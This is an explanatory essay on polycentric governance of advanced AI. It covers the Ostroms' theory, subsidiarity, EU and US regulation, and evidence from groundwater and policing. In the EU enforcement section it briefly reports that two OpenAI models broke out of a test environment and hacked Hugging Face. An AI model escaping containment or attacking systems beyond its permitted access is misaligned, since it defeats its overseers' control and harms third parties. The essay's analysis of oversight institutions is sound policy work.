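# Polycentric governance of advanced AI as an alternative to a single world authority

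## What is polycentric governance, and what is it an alternative to?

Polycentric governance is rule by many formally independent authorities that have overlapping responsibilities and take one another into account under some shared rules. Governments, courts, professional bodies and companies can all be such authorities, which are usually called decision centres. Political scientists developed the idea for American cities in the 1960s, and later scholars applied it to fisheries, forests and the climate. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken it up because it bears on whether humanity needs a single procedure for deciding about advanced AI in order to control it.

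If the answer is yes, humanity has a problem, since no such procedure exists. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance, and expects distributed governance to remain the main way of coordinating it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that treaties, standards bodies and multilateral agreements could bring enough coordination on basic rights, technical compatibility and existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) while countries keep different rules on the rest. Both works rely on the ideas of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her research on how people govern shared resources. Whether her ideas can support such a large conclusion depends first on what "polycentric" means, which scholars have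 not fully agreed on.

### How the definition grew

A typical American metropolitan area in the 1950s contained many cities, counties and special districts, often serving the same streets. Reformers saw this overlap as a problem and wanted to merge them all into one metropolitan government. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband and collaborator), Tiebout and Warren (1961) doubted that the overlap was a problem. They called the merged government "Gargantua", a name already in use, and proposed that the existing arrangement might be a polycentric political system, with many centres of decision making that are formally independent of each other. They wrote that whether the centres actually act independently or depend on one another is an empirical question in each case. The centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and cooperate,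 or use some mechanism to settle their conflicts, so that their behaviour becomes consistent and predictable.

One of their examples was Lakewood, a city in Los Angeles County that incorporated in 1954 and bought most of its public services by contract. The county priced policing as a package of one patrol car on continuous duty plus supporting services. A city under this plan could buy from the county, look for another supplier or provide its own policing. So the city decided how much policing its residents would get, and the county produced it. Neither took orders from the other, but both were subject to California law, which gave the city its legal existence and made its contracts enforceable.

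Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected, in their 1961 article, the general system of rules within which independent centres adjust to one another. He took the correction from Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher who seems to have introduced the term in 1951. Polanyi contrasted two ways of organising a large task. In one, a superior directs subordinates. In the other, many participants act independently, watch what the others do and adjust, all within common rules. His model was science, in which researchers choose their own problems and build on one another's results without anyone directing the whole. He thought markets worked the same way, provided the law protected property and enforced contracts.

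Polanyi implied that some oligarchy must hold ultimate authority over government itself. Thomas Hobbes and the jurist John Austin had drawn a harsher conclusion, that whoever finally makes and enforces the law stands above it. If they are right, every polycentric order depends on a single authority, and a polycentric order for the whole world would need a world government. Ostrom replied with an argument from *The Federalist*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the United States Constitution. A constitution can divide the powers of government among several bodies, give each the means to block the others, and let citizens take officials to court. It then has many partial enforcers and needs no final one. Ostrom added that it also needs citizens who are ready to disobey an unlawful order and accept the punishment if they lose their case. His argument seems right,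 at least for a country with working courts and elections. It is less convincing for relations among states that have their own armies and no common court that can compel them.

*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) gives the fullest later definition, which has three components: many decision centres; a single overarching system of rules, which may be enforced by institutions or a shared culture; and an unplanned order that arises as the centres compete and adjust to one another. The definition comes with some demanding conditions. The centres must put their different methods into practice, not merely voice different opinions. Lower levels must be able to make operational decisions without asking higher ones. The centres must also find the rules useful, because otherwise they would have little reason to follow or enforce them.

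Aligica and Tarko also list ways a polycentric order can break down. Established centres may shut out newcomers until one has a monopoly. Centres may also fight over territory or stop regarding the rules as legitimate, and then the strongest decides. Breakdown can end in two opposite ways, with a single ruler or in violent chaos, and a polycentric order has to avoid both.

Scholars disagree over the definition of polycentric governance in a way that matters for AI. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reports that some reserve the term for arrangements that coordinate effectively, while others think effectiveness has to be established case by case. *Polycentric Governance* (Tarko, 2015) follows the first usage, applying the term only to the productive subset of unplanned orders. The second usage is safer, because if success is part of the meaning,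 "polycentric governance works" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a dangerous technology. It is better to define an arrangement as polycentric if it has overlapping independent centres, mutual adjustment and shared rules, and to ask separately whether it is effective.

### What it is easily confused with

Polycentric governance is most often confused with decentralisation. In a decentralised system, a central authority delegates some of its power and can take it back. The British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, for example, and London had no legal power to stop it. Each decision centre in a polycentric system holds its authority in its own right, so a ministry with forty regional offices is still one centre because the offices only have the authority it delegates to them.

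Anarchy also has many centres and no ruler, but Aligica and Tarko count only its peaceful forms as polycentric. They argue that these forms are peaceful because they have working rules. For example, merchants who trade regularly often set up their own arbitration because it costs less than going to court, and they accept its rulings because they want to keep trading. Rival militias in a collapsed state are just as independent of one another, but no common rule restrains them.

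Federalism is closer to polycentric governance. It divides powers constitutionally between a central government and member governments, neither of which can abolish the other. Vincent Ostrom thought American federalism was deliberately designed to be polycentric, and he pointed out that the FBI does not simply duplicate the work of state and local police, although all of them investigate crime in the same places. But a polycentric order can do without a central government, as science does, and its centres need not each cover a separate territory. A person can therefore favour polycentric governance of AI and oppose a world federation.

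International lawyers and political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several international institutions that have overlapping mandates on one issue and no clear hierarchy among them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses it for three or more regimes whose interactions may cause trouble, and gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, so it was working against the aims of the climate treaties. Governments amended the protocol at Kigali, nearly three decades after they first agreed it. This regime complex may count as polycentric because its members did adjust, though very slowly.

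The last alternative is fragmentation, in which authorities don't adjust to one another. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, treats the difference as one of degree. A fragmented system has several authorities with overlapping jurisdictions and little more. It becomes "proto-polycentric" once they adjust to one another and try out new kinds of institution, and polycentric once an overall order emerges that performs well at every scale. This last step again makes success part of the definition. Ostrom and colleagues give an example of fragmentation. A city discharges its sewage just below its own boundary, and the people downstream have no voice in the decision. Each town has a government, but nothing connects the two. On this reading, calling AI governance fragmented, as Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) does, is a complaint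 about missing connections between governing bodies rather than about how many there are.

### The centralised alternatives

People who want "one authority for AI" can mean very different things. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues falls under a single global institution.

A world state is the most centralized alternative to polycentric governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the idea as all humankind united under one common political authority. In its strongest form, that authority would have supreme power to make laws, carry them out, judge disputes and use force. According to the entry, most contemporary liberal theorists think such a state is unnecessary for dealing with war, global poverty or environmental catastrophe,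 but this does not mean they endorse the present system of sovereign states. Polycentric proposals for AI fall in the wide space between that system and a world state.

States would give up much less authority to a treaty body with binding votes. They stay sovereign in general but agree in advance to obey its votes on certain matters, even votes they oppose. On the United Nations Security Council, for example, nine of the fifteen members can bind every UN member state on questions of peace and security, unless one of the five permanent members casts a veto. An equivalent body for AI might vote to forbid a type of training, and national governments would then have to enforce the ban on their own companies.

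Cihon and colleagues describe trade governance as highly, though not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization. Its rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them, so a body that governs one subject can shape decisions on others.

The most modest version is one agency for one issue. It might cover only high-risk uses, such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberwarfare, or only the hardware that large AI systems depend on. Cihon and colleagues mention both possibilities and deliberately don't choose between them.

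Polycentric governance is, strictly, an alternative to a single world-level decision procedure, meaning one body or voting rule whose decisions about AI bind every country and company. A world state would have such a procedure, and so would a treaty body with universal membership and a general mandate over AI. A single-issue agency may have one for its own issue but can still be part of an order that is otherwise polycentric. Vincent Ostrom held that a mainly polycentric system may contain elements with a single centre, and that a mainly single-centred system may contain polycentric elements. The dispute is therefore mainly about which decisions, if any, need a single procedure, and how minimal the shared rules can be.

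### Why the kind of good matters

The case for large authorities rests mostly on spillovers, which economists call externalities: effects on people outside a transaction. A refinery that fills the neighbourhood with smoke is the standard example. Its managers have little incentive to install costly equipment to reduce the smoke, because other people breathe it. Ostrom and colleagues see much of the business of government as making decision-makers take such effects into account. That works only if the government's boundaries include both the source and the people it harms.

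How hard this is depends on the good. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by two properties, both of which vary by degree. One is subtractability, or how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. The other is how hard it is to keep people from benefiting.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater | Public goods: peace and security, knowledge, weather forecasts |
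| **Easy to exclude people** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs, day-care centres |

Different parts of AI fall into different cells. An hour on a specialised chip is a private good. A model that its owner rents out to subscribers resembles a toll good, as long as there is spare capacity. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good on a very large scale, because one person's safety doesn't reduce another's and no one can withhold it from a country that didn't contribute. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others, a problem economists call free riding.

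The table also shows a limit to what Elinor Ostrom's work can prove. Her best-known field studies concern common-pool resources, which differ from public goods in one of the two properties. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reasons from her studies of water and fisheries to the governance of AI. That analogy could hold, but it needs its own argument, because the success of fishing villages does not establish it. People who overuse a fishery usually see their catches shrink, and they can often see who is taking too much. A dangerous AI project might give its neighbours no comparable warning.

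### Frontier AI in brief

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer builds such a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well, and then trains it further to carry out tasks. This takes compute, meaning very large quantities of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Only a few firms can design or manufacture the advanced chips, and a leading developer also needs billions of dollars, a great deal of electricity, and researchers whom every rival is trying to hire. As a result, only a handful of companies can build frontier models. Most are American, and Chinese firms are some way behind. Running a finished model costs far less than making one, though, and some developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify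 such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A 2026 paper from Chatham House also argues that the industry could become more multipolar, making it harder for one or two actors to dominate. An authority over AI may therefore have to deal with both a few large developers and a great many users of the models they release.

### What would count as control

In the 1961 article, Ostrom and colleagues also asked what size a public organisation should have. Their first criterion was that its boundaries must include the events it is supposed to control. Pasadena failed this criterion because its severe smog came from air shared across southern California, which no city there could clean up alone. County districts took over the task, and when these proved too small, the state government took on more and more of it. The other criteria were efficiency, political representation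 and local self-determination, and Ostrom and colleagues admitted that the four sometimes conflict.

Advanced AI needs a somewhat different test, because a mistake may be impossible to undo. Control is collective only if the arrangement covers everyone able to cause the harm, acts in time, can stop a project, and is accountable to the people affected.

Reach matters because strict rules for nine developers do little good if a tenth can cause the same disaster from somewhere else. Pasadena faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Timeliness depends on how fast the danger grows, so no fixed number of months can serve as a threshold. Central bodies struggle with this as much as scattered ones do. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Some institution must also have the power to stop a project,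 beyond publishing guidelines or fining a company afterwards. It must be able to halt a training run or block a release, and have the developer comply even when a great deal of money is at stake.

Answerability makes the control collective. If three companies quietly agreed to halt a dangerous project, they might do so quickly and effectively, but nobody else would have had a part in the decision. Ostrom and colleagues distinguish the public, which is everyone a decision affects, from the political community, which is everyone the deciders actually take into account. Ideally the two are the same. The public for a playground is a neighbourhood, while for frontier AI it may be nearly everyone alive. Developers and their governments currently have to take far fewer people into account.

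## Which decisions belong at which level?

Subsidiarity, the usual principle for dividing decisions between levels of government, holds that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. Applied to AI, it favours lower levels for some decisions and higher levels for others, so it is not a general argument for decentralisation, even though politicians mostly invoke it against central power.

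### The European test

The best-known legal version of subsidiarity is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. It doesn't apply where the Union has exclusive competence, as it does over customs and trade policy. Elsewhere, the Union may act only if the member states can't sufficiently achieve a proposal's objectives through national, regional or local government, and the Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects.

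Both conditions must be met. If France and Poland can each handle a problem adequately, the Union may not take it over merely because it would do slightly better. If they can't, the Union may step in only if it would do better than they do. The same goes for a world authority over AI. Showing that no country can control the technology alone does not show that a global body could.

The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* gives subsidiarity two purposes: to protect the member states' ability to decide, and to authorise the Union to step in when they cannot do the job. The principle can therefore move decisions up as well as down. According to an article on the website E-IR, its core idea is that the burden of proof falls on the central agency. That is a sensible default when people can see and fix local mistakes. It is riskier for a dangerous training run, because an accident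 might be the first proof that central control was needed, so there is a case for reversing the burden.

The legal scholar Gareth Davies pointed out in 2006 that the test takes the Union's objectives as given. This is a serious weakness, because whoever words the objective largely determines the level. By definition, no state can achieve identical rules for chatbots in all 27 member states alone, but most states can probably keep schoolchildren safe from bad chatbots without the Union.

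### Where the principle came from

The idea is much older than the European Union. Political Theology's *Subsidiarity from Below* traces one version to the Synod of Emden in 1571, where Reformed churches agreed that no church should have authority over another. The synod would deal only with matters that congregations and their district assemblies could not settle. Johannes Althusius, later Emden's chief legal officer, built a political theory on a similar principle. In his theory, families and guilds form cities, cities form provinces, and provinces form a commonwealth. American Reformer's *From Consociatio to Subsidiarity* explains that each association keeps its autonomy and gives particular powers to the level above by voluntary agreement, while elected overseers check the rulers. Endo (2001) describes this as a theory of shareable sovereignty.

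Catholic social teaching starts from what people need to flourish. Pope Pius XI wrote in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931) that it is unjust for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The larger one should help them instead, and the name of this principle, subsidiarity, comes from the Latin word for help. *Survey Article* (Føllesdal 1998) gives a more economic definition, in which powers stay with the lower units unless a central unit would be more efficient or effective.

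These versions can conflict. Suppose a national ministry would be slightly better than schools at choosing their chatbots. The ministry should choose under Føllesdal's definition. Pius XI would leave the choice with the schools as long as they could manage it, though the ministry might test products for them. Althusius would ask whether the communities concerned had agreed to hand over the choice. Article 5(3) is closest to Pius XI, since a slight improvement wouldn't justify taking the decision away from the schools.

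### Matching boundaries to effects

Economists have tried to make the choice of level more precise. Mancur Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence (1969) is that the people who benefit from a collective good should be the ones who pay for it, and that a government's boundary should enclose exactly those people. If the benefits spill over the boundary, the government provides too little of the good because it ignores what outsiders gain. If the boundary is too wide, people who gain nothing have to pay, and they may vote the good down. Olson accepted that this called for a separate institution for every collective good with its own boundary, an arrangement similar to the overlapping city governments that the Ostroms defended.

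Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem (1972) applies when there are no spillovers, meaning that a good's effects stay within each locality. If local governments can also provide the good as cheaply as the centre, letting each locality choose its own amount does at least as well as any uniform amount, because people in different places want different amounts.

An example shows how spillovers change this. Suppose two countries each decide how many units, *h*, of some AI service to allow. A country's own net benefit is *bh* − *h*²/2, where *b* measures how much its people want the service. Let *b* be 2 in a cautious country and 6 in a keen one. Left alone, each country maximises its own benefit by setting *h* equal to *b*. The cautious country gains 2 and the keen one gains 18, for a total of 20. The best uniform rule allows 4 units in each country and yields a total of 16.

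Now suppose each unit in one country does harm *s* to the other. Countries that ignore this harm still choose 2 and 6 units, so the total falls to 20 − 8*s*. The best uniform rule allows 4 − *s* units in each country, for a total of (4 − *s*)².

| Harm to the other country per unit (*s*) | Total if each country decides alone | Total under the best uniform rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
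| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −4 | 1 |

Some spillover therefore doesn't rule out local choice, and the uniform rule does better only when *s* exceeds 2. The countries can also make a common decision that isn't uniform. When *s* is 3, they would do better still by agreeing that the keen country may have 3 units and the cautious one none, for a total of 4.5. This is hard to apply to AI because governments disagree about *s*, and nobody can measure it for the worst risks.

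The philosopher Thomas Pogge is more concerned with what people are owed. In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992) he proposed dispersing sovereignty vertically across neighbourhoods, towns, provinces, states, regions and the world, with no level dominant. He thought states held too much authority, and that some of it should move to lower levels and some to higher ones. He answered the objection that someone must have final authority much as Vincent Ostrom did, by arguing that constitutional democracies work without any such person or body.

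Pogge holds that everyone significantly and legitimately affected by a political decision should have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it. This standard can differ a lot from efficiency, because a calculation that measures benefits by what people would pay gives little weight to poor countries, whereas Pogge would give a farmer in Malawi about as much say over a catastrophic risk as a programmer in San Francisco. Pogge's standard seems better for risks to everyone's life, although it is far harder to put into practice.

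### Six decisions about AI

All these approaches require knowing who bears the effects of a decision and who can act on it. The answers differ greatly across six AI decisions.

| Decision | Who bears the effects | Who is able to act | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in schools | Pupils, parents and teachers | Schools and education authorities | School or district, within national rules on privacy and child protection |
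| Medical AI | Patients wherever hospitals use the product | Medical regulators and hospitals | National or regional approval, with local checks |
| Self-driving cars | Road users, mostly near where the cars operate | Vehicle regulators and road authorities | National or regional vehicle standards, with local control of operation |
| Chip exports | Buyers, and anyone whom the buyers' AI could threaten | The few governments that host key suppliers | Joint decision by those governments, ideally under world-level rules |
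| Training above a dangerous-capability threshold | Potentially everyone | Developers, and the governments that host them or their compute | World-level rule, with national enforcement |
| Releasing open weights | Users everywhere, and anyone whom a malicious user could harm | The developer and its government, before release | The developer for ordinary models, world level for dangerous ones |

Medical AI shows why a single level of governance is often not enough. Few hospitals could test every product themselves, so a shared regulator saves them much work. But a product can perform differently from one hospital to another. Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that a sepsis-prediction tool used at hundreds of American hospitals did much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than its developer had reported. A hospital therefore needs the authority to check an approved product and to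 switch it off.

Decisions about self-driving cars divide in a similar way, since brakes and sensors can meet one standard across a continent while street layouts and emergency services are local. In practice, the government closest to the problem doesn't always get to decide. In August 2023, a California state commission allowed two companies to expand their paid robotaxi services in San Francisco despite the city's objections. Two months later, one of the cars dragged a pedestrian, and another state agency suspended that company's permits.

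Decisions about chip exports are hard to assign to a level because only a few of the countries they affect are able to act. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. One of these governments can do a lot alone, but if it blocks a sale, a foreign competitor may make the sale instead, and the restriction would achieve nothing. This is a reason to decide jointly. Pogge's standard would also give some influence to people in the countries that cannot buy the chips, which would be hard to combine with a policy meant to keep a rival behind.

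Under almost any version of subsidiarity, decisions about a potentially catastrophic training run belong at world level, because the people at risk live everywhere. But subsidiarity also requires that the higher level do better, and no existing world body has the staff or legal power to inspect a training run, let alone stop one. For now, the governments that host the developers are the only level that can act. Subsidiarity therefore favours a common rule that these governments enforce at home, and it favours building a world body only if that body would be competent.

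Who should decide whether to release a model's weights depends on who could be harmed. The developer of a small translation model can make that decision alone. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it would put every country at risk, so the decision belongs at the international level. Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published, so the body responsible for the decision has to be in place before then.

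Under subsidiarity, then, decisions about schools belong at the local level and decisions about the most dangerous training runs at the global level. Someone who accepts the principle can consistently support both a school board's veto and a worldwide ban.

### Would nesting the authorities work?

If different decisions belong at different levels, the levels need to work together. Shackelford and Dockery (2019), in *Governing AI*, observed that state, national and international regulators were all considering rules for AI with little sense of how their efforts could reinforce one another. They proposed nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, with smaller authorities working inside larger ones and each handling its own tasks. They drew on research into polycentric governance and paid special attention to self-driving cars.

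Cars fit the proposal well. A United Nations forum in Geneva already harmonises vehicle regulations, national regulators apply or adapt them, and local authorities run the roads. At the middle level, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission briefed member states in November 2026 on national frameworks for testing self-driving cars on real roads. Medical AI and school chatbots would fit nesting about as well, because each has an outer authority that can set minimum rules and leave the rest to lower levels.

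Nesting works less well for chip exports, because the supplier countries share no common authority and China is mainly a target of the controls. For dangerous training and open weights, the arrangement would need an outermost layer that includes both the United States and China. Shackelford and Dockery named the right governments, but the institution needed to nest them does not exist.

The chief executive of Anthropic has suggested a somewhat similar plan. Amodei (2026) recalls its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and the United States seeks coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The plan has the considerable advantage of giving each level something it can do now. But it leaves most of the world's population with no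 part in setting the pace, so it falls well short of Pogge's standard.

### Who decides the level in Europe?

Authorities often disagree about which level should make a decision, and someone has to settle the dispute. German constitutional lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the authority to decide who has authority. In the European Union, this power is shared unusually widely.

A protocol in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires the European Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law, including on regional and local aspects where appropriate. The Commission may skip this step in cases of exceptional urgency but must give reasons. National parliaments can then object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, and the Commission must review it if their objections carry a third of the votes. Parliaments reached this threshold three times in the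 procedure's first decade. The Commission withdrew one of the proposals, while denying that it had breached subsidiarity, and kept the other two.

The courts have not done much more. *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword* examines why subsidiarity has played such a minor role in the case law of the European Court of Justice. Judges may be reluctant to overrule a political judgement about which level would do better, and it isn't obvious that they would judge that question well. Not everyone accepts that the European court has the last word, either. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow one of its rulings, holding that the European institutions had exceeded their powers.

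The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, divides the work roughly as the six decisions would suggest. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models, since a company sells the same model in Portugal as in Finland. National authorities supervise most systems with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a national authority restricts a system and another member state objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. The Act largely leaves out military uses and national security, which the member states have kept for themselves.

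Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a few days before that date, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments are even less prepared. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, and by March 2026 only eight had done so (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

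The Union has also postponed the rules that mainly national authorities will enforce. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, moves the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the Union has only given itself more time.

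The upper level was tested in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the Union and what they had changed since, Uuk reports. The AI Office was the right body to put these questions, since no national regulator could have covered the whole case. It is less clear whether the Office can check the answers. An open letter from civil society groups, which Uuk also describes, warned that the strictest obligations still rest on what companies declare about themselves.

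### The American fight over state laws

American law has no equivalent of Article 5(3). Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on anything within its own powers, including interstate commerce, without showing that the states have failed. In 2025 the House of Representatives tried to preempt state regulation of AI with a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 that July. Preemption has since returned in a new form, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted it might.

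Meanwhile, the states legislated. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they plan to handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

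Supporters of federal preemption have a good argument about spillovers. According to Lawfare, companies don't train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how they train changes the product for the whole country. Kevin Frazier goes further in the Yale Journal on Regulation, arguing that frontier models belong exclusively under the national government because of dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons. But an engineered virus would not stop at the American border, so if the reach of the harm decides the level, the national government is too small as well.

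A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Nevada let a company train a dangerous model, every other state would share the risk, which is a strong reason for a federal floor. A ceiling needs a different justification, that strict states heavily burden everyone else. Lawfare's argument might justify a ceiling that overrides a state law dictating how to train a model. It is a much weaker argument for overriding the California and New York laws, because requiring companies to publish safety plans and report accidents hardly changes the product that people in Ohio receive.

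The White House wants a federal ceiling on AI regulation. Its framework for Congress calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty discordant ones, according to Just Security, which counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states. Here again, the appropriate level depends largely on how the objective is worded, because no state can achieve national uniformity but several have shown that they can require a safety plan.

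Congress has considered several proposals to preempt state AI laws in 2026. A bipartisan draft in June would have suspended state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A time limit is useful because it forces Congress to reconsider which level of government should make the rules. The sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a reworked bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The sponsors narrowed its preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, Stan reported in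 September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft combined a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations with a revenue test of $500 million, and let courts halt a model for 45 days. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case against it. The court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

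The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but not state laws on, for example, child safety. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules. This would be very hard to defend under a test like Article 5(3), because the draft takes a power away from the states without giving the federal government a clearly better version of it.

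Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough". He said the draft was a translation of Anthropic's existing proposals, had been shared with a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Cimino had dealt with details and missed the central problem.

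None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws stand. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, will then take control. They may want stronger federal rules, but those rules could be either a floor or a ceiling for state laws.

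No one has the authority to settle which level decides when countries disagree, not even the contested authority of the European court, let alone the power of Congress. Each government that hosts a frontier developer decides for itself whether a training run is a domestic matter. The European Union has backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). President Trump, however, has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The American government can therefore keep the decision at national level by declining to discuss it.

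## Where has polycentric governance worked, and on what scale?

The best evidence that independent authorities can govern something together comes from fairly small places, such as groundwater basins, metropolitan areas and irrigation canals. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected much of it from the 1960s onwards, and around 2010 she extended the argument to climate change. The evidence is weaker at larger scales. The clearest global success, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, depended on a single treaty.

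### Groundwater and police

Ostrom's doctoral thesis (1965) was about the West Basin, a groundwater basin under coastal Los Angeles County. Cities and companies were pumping out water faster than it was naturally replaced, and seawater was seeping in. None of them had much reason to stop alone, because a neighbour could pump whatever they left in the ground. They worked on the problem in several forums at once, meeting monthly in a private association, fighting over their rights in court, and getting the legislature and then the voters to approve a special district that would charge pumpers and use the money to refill the basin. A court settled the users' shares in 1961, sixteen years after the first lawsuit.

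Polycentric governance worked in the groundwater basin, which no single agency ran. It also depended on the state of California, whose courts could enforce the shares against anyone who pumped too much. The users had time to argue for sixteen years because seawater moves slowly through the ground.

Ostrom next studied the police. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) describes official proposals to cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%. None of the main proposals cited any evidence that this would help.

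Ostrom's teams tested the idea by comparing suburbs that had their own small police forces with similar neighbourhoods inside big cities. They asked residents of both about their experience of crime, what the police had done and how good the service was. In Indianapolis they compared three small towns with three nearby city neighbourhoods. In studies of this kind, forces serving fewer than 20,000 people did better than forces serving 200,000 to 450,000, at similar or lower cost.

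Most of those places were white and middle-class, so Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, tried a less favourable case. They compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor Black villages outside Chicago, with three similar neighbourhoods in the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, paid part-time officers $1.60 an hour and often lost its best people to richer suburbs. Chicago spent over 14 times as much on each neighbourhood. Yet on eight questions about the quality of police service, the villagers' ratings were similar to the city residents' on four and higher on the other four.

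Two villages are a small sample, and residents' opinions are an imperfect measure of policing. The villages also relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work. One was known as a speed trap, and until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its police budget. Much of the cost had therefore fallen on passing drivers, who had no vote there, and a survey of residents can't measure that kind of spillover.

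A 1972 study in St. Louis covered 44 neighbourhoods and 29 police forces. Ostrom's teams never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures.

The widest study covered 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states. Ostrom and colleagues counted 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes, and half of the patrol agencies had fewer than ten full-time officers. Even so, they found very little real duplication. A town's police might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight and leave the rest of the night to the county sheriff. Elsewhere, the state police might cover the freeways while the city police covered the other streets. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, often without a formal agreement.

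Small forces could manage because they didn't provide every service themselves. Many departments ran their own radio, but only 83 crime laboratories served all 80 areas. Ostrom and Parks (1999) later found that the most efficient departments produced more with the same resources in areas with many separate patrol forces. Efficiency was also higher where only a few providers ran radio and crime laboratories. AI regulators might benefit from a similar division, with many regulators relying on a few well-equipped laboratories to test models.

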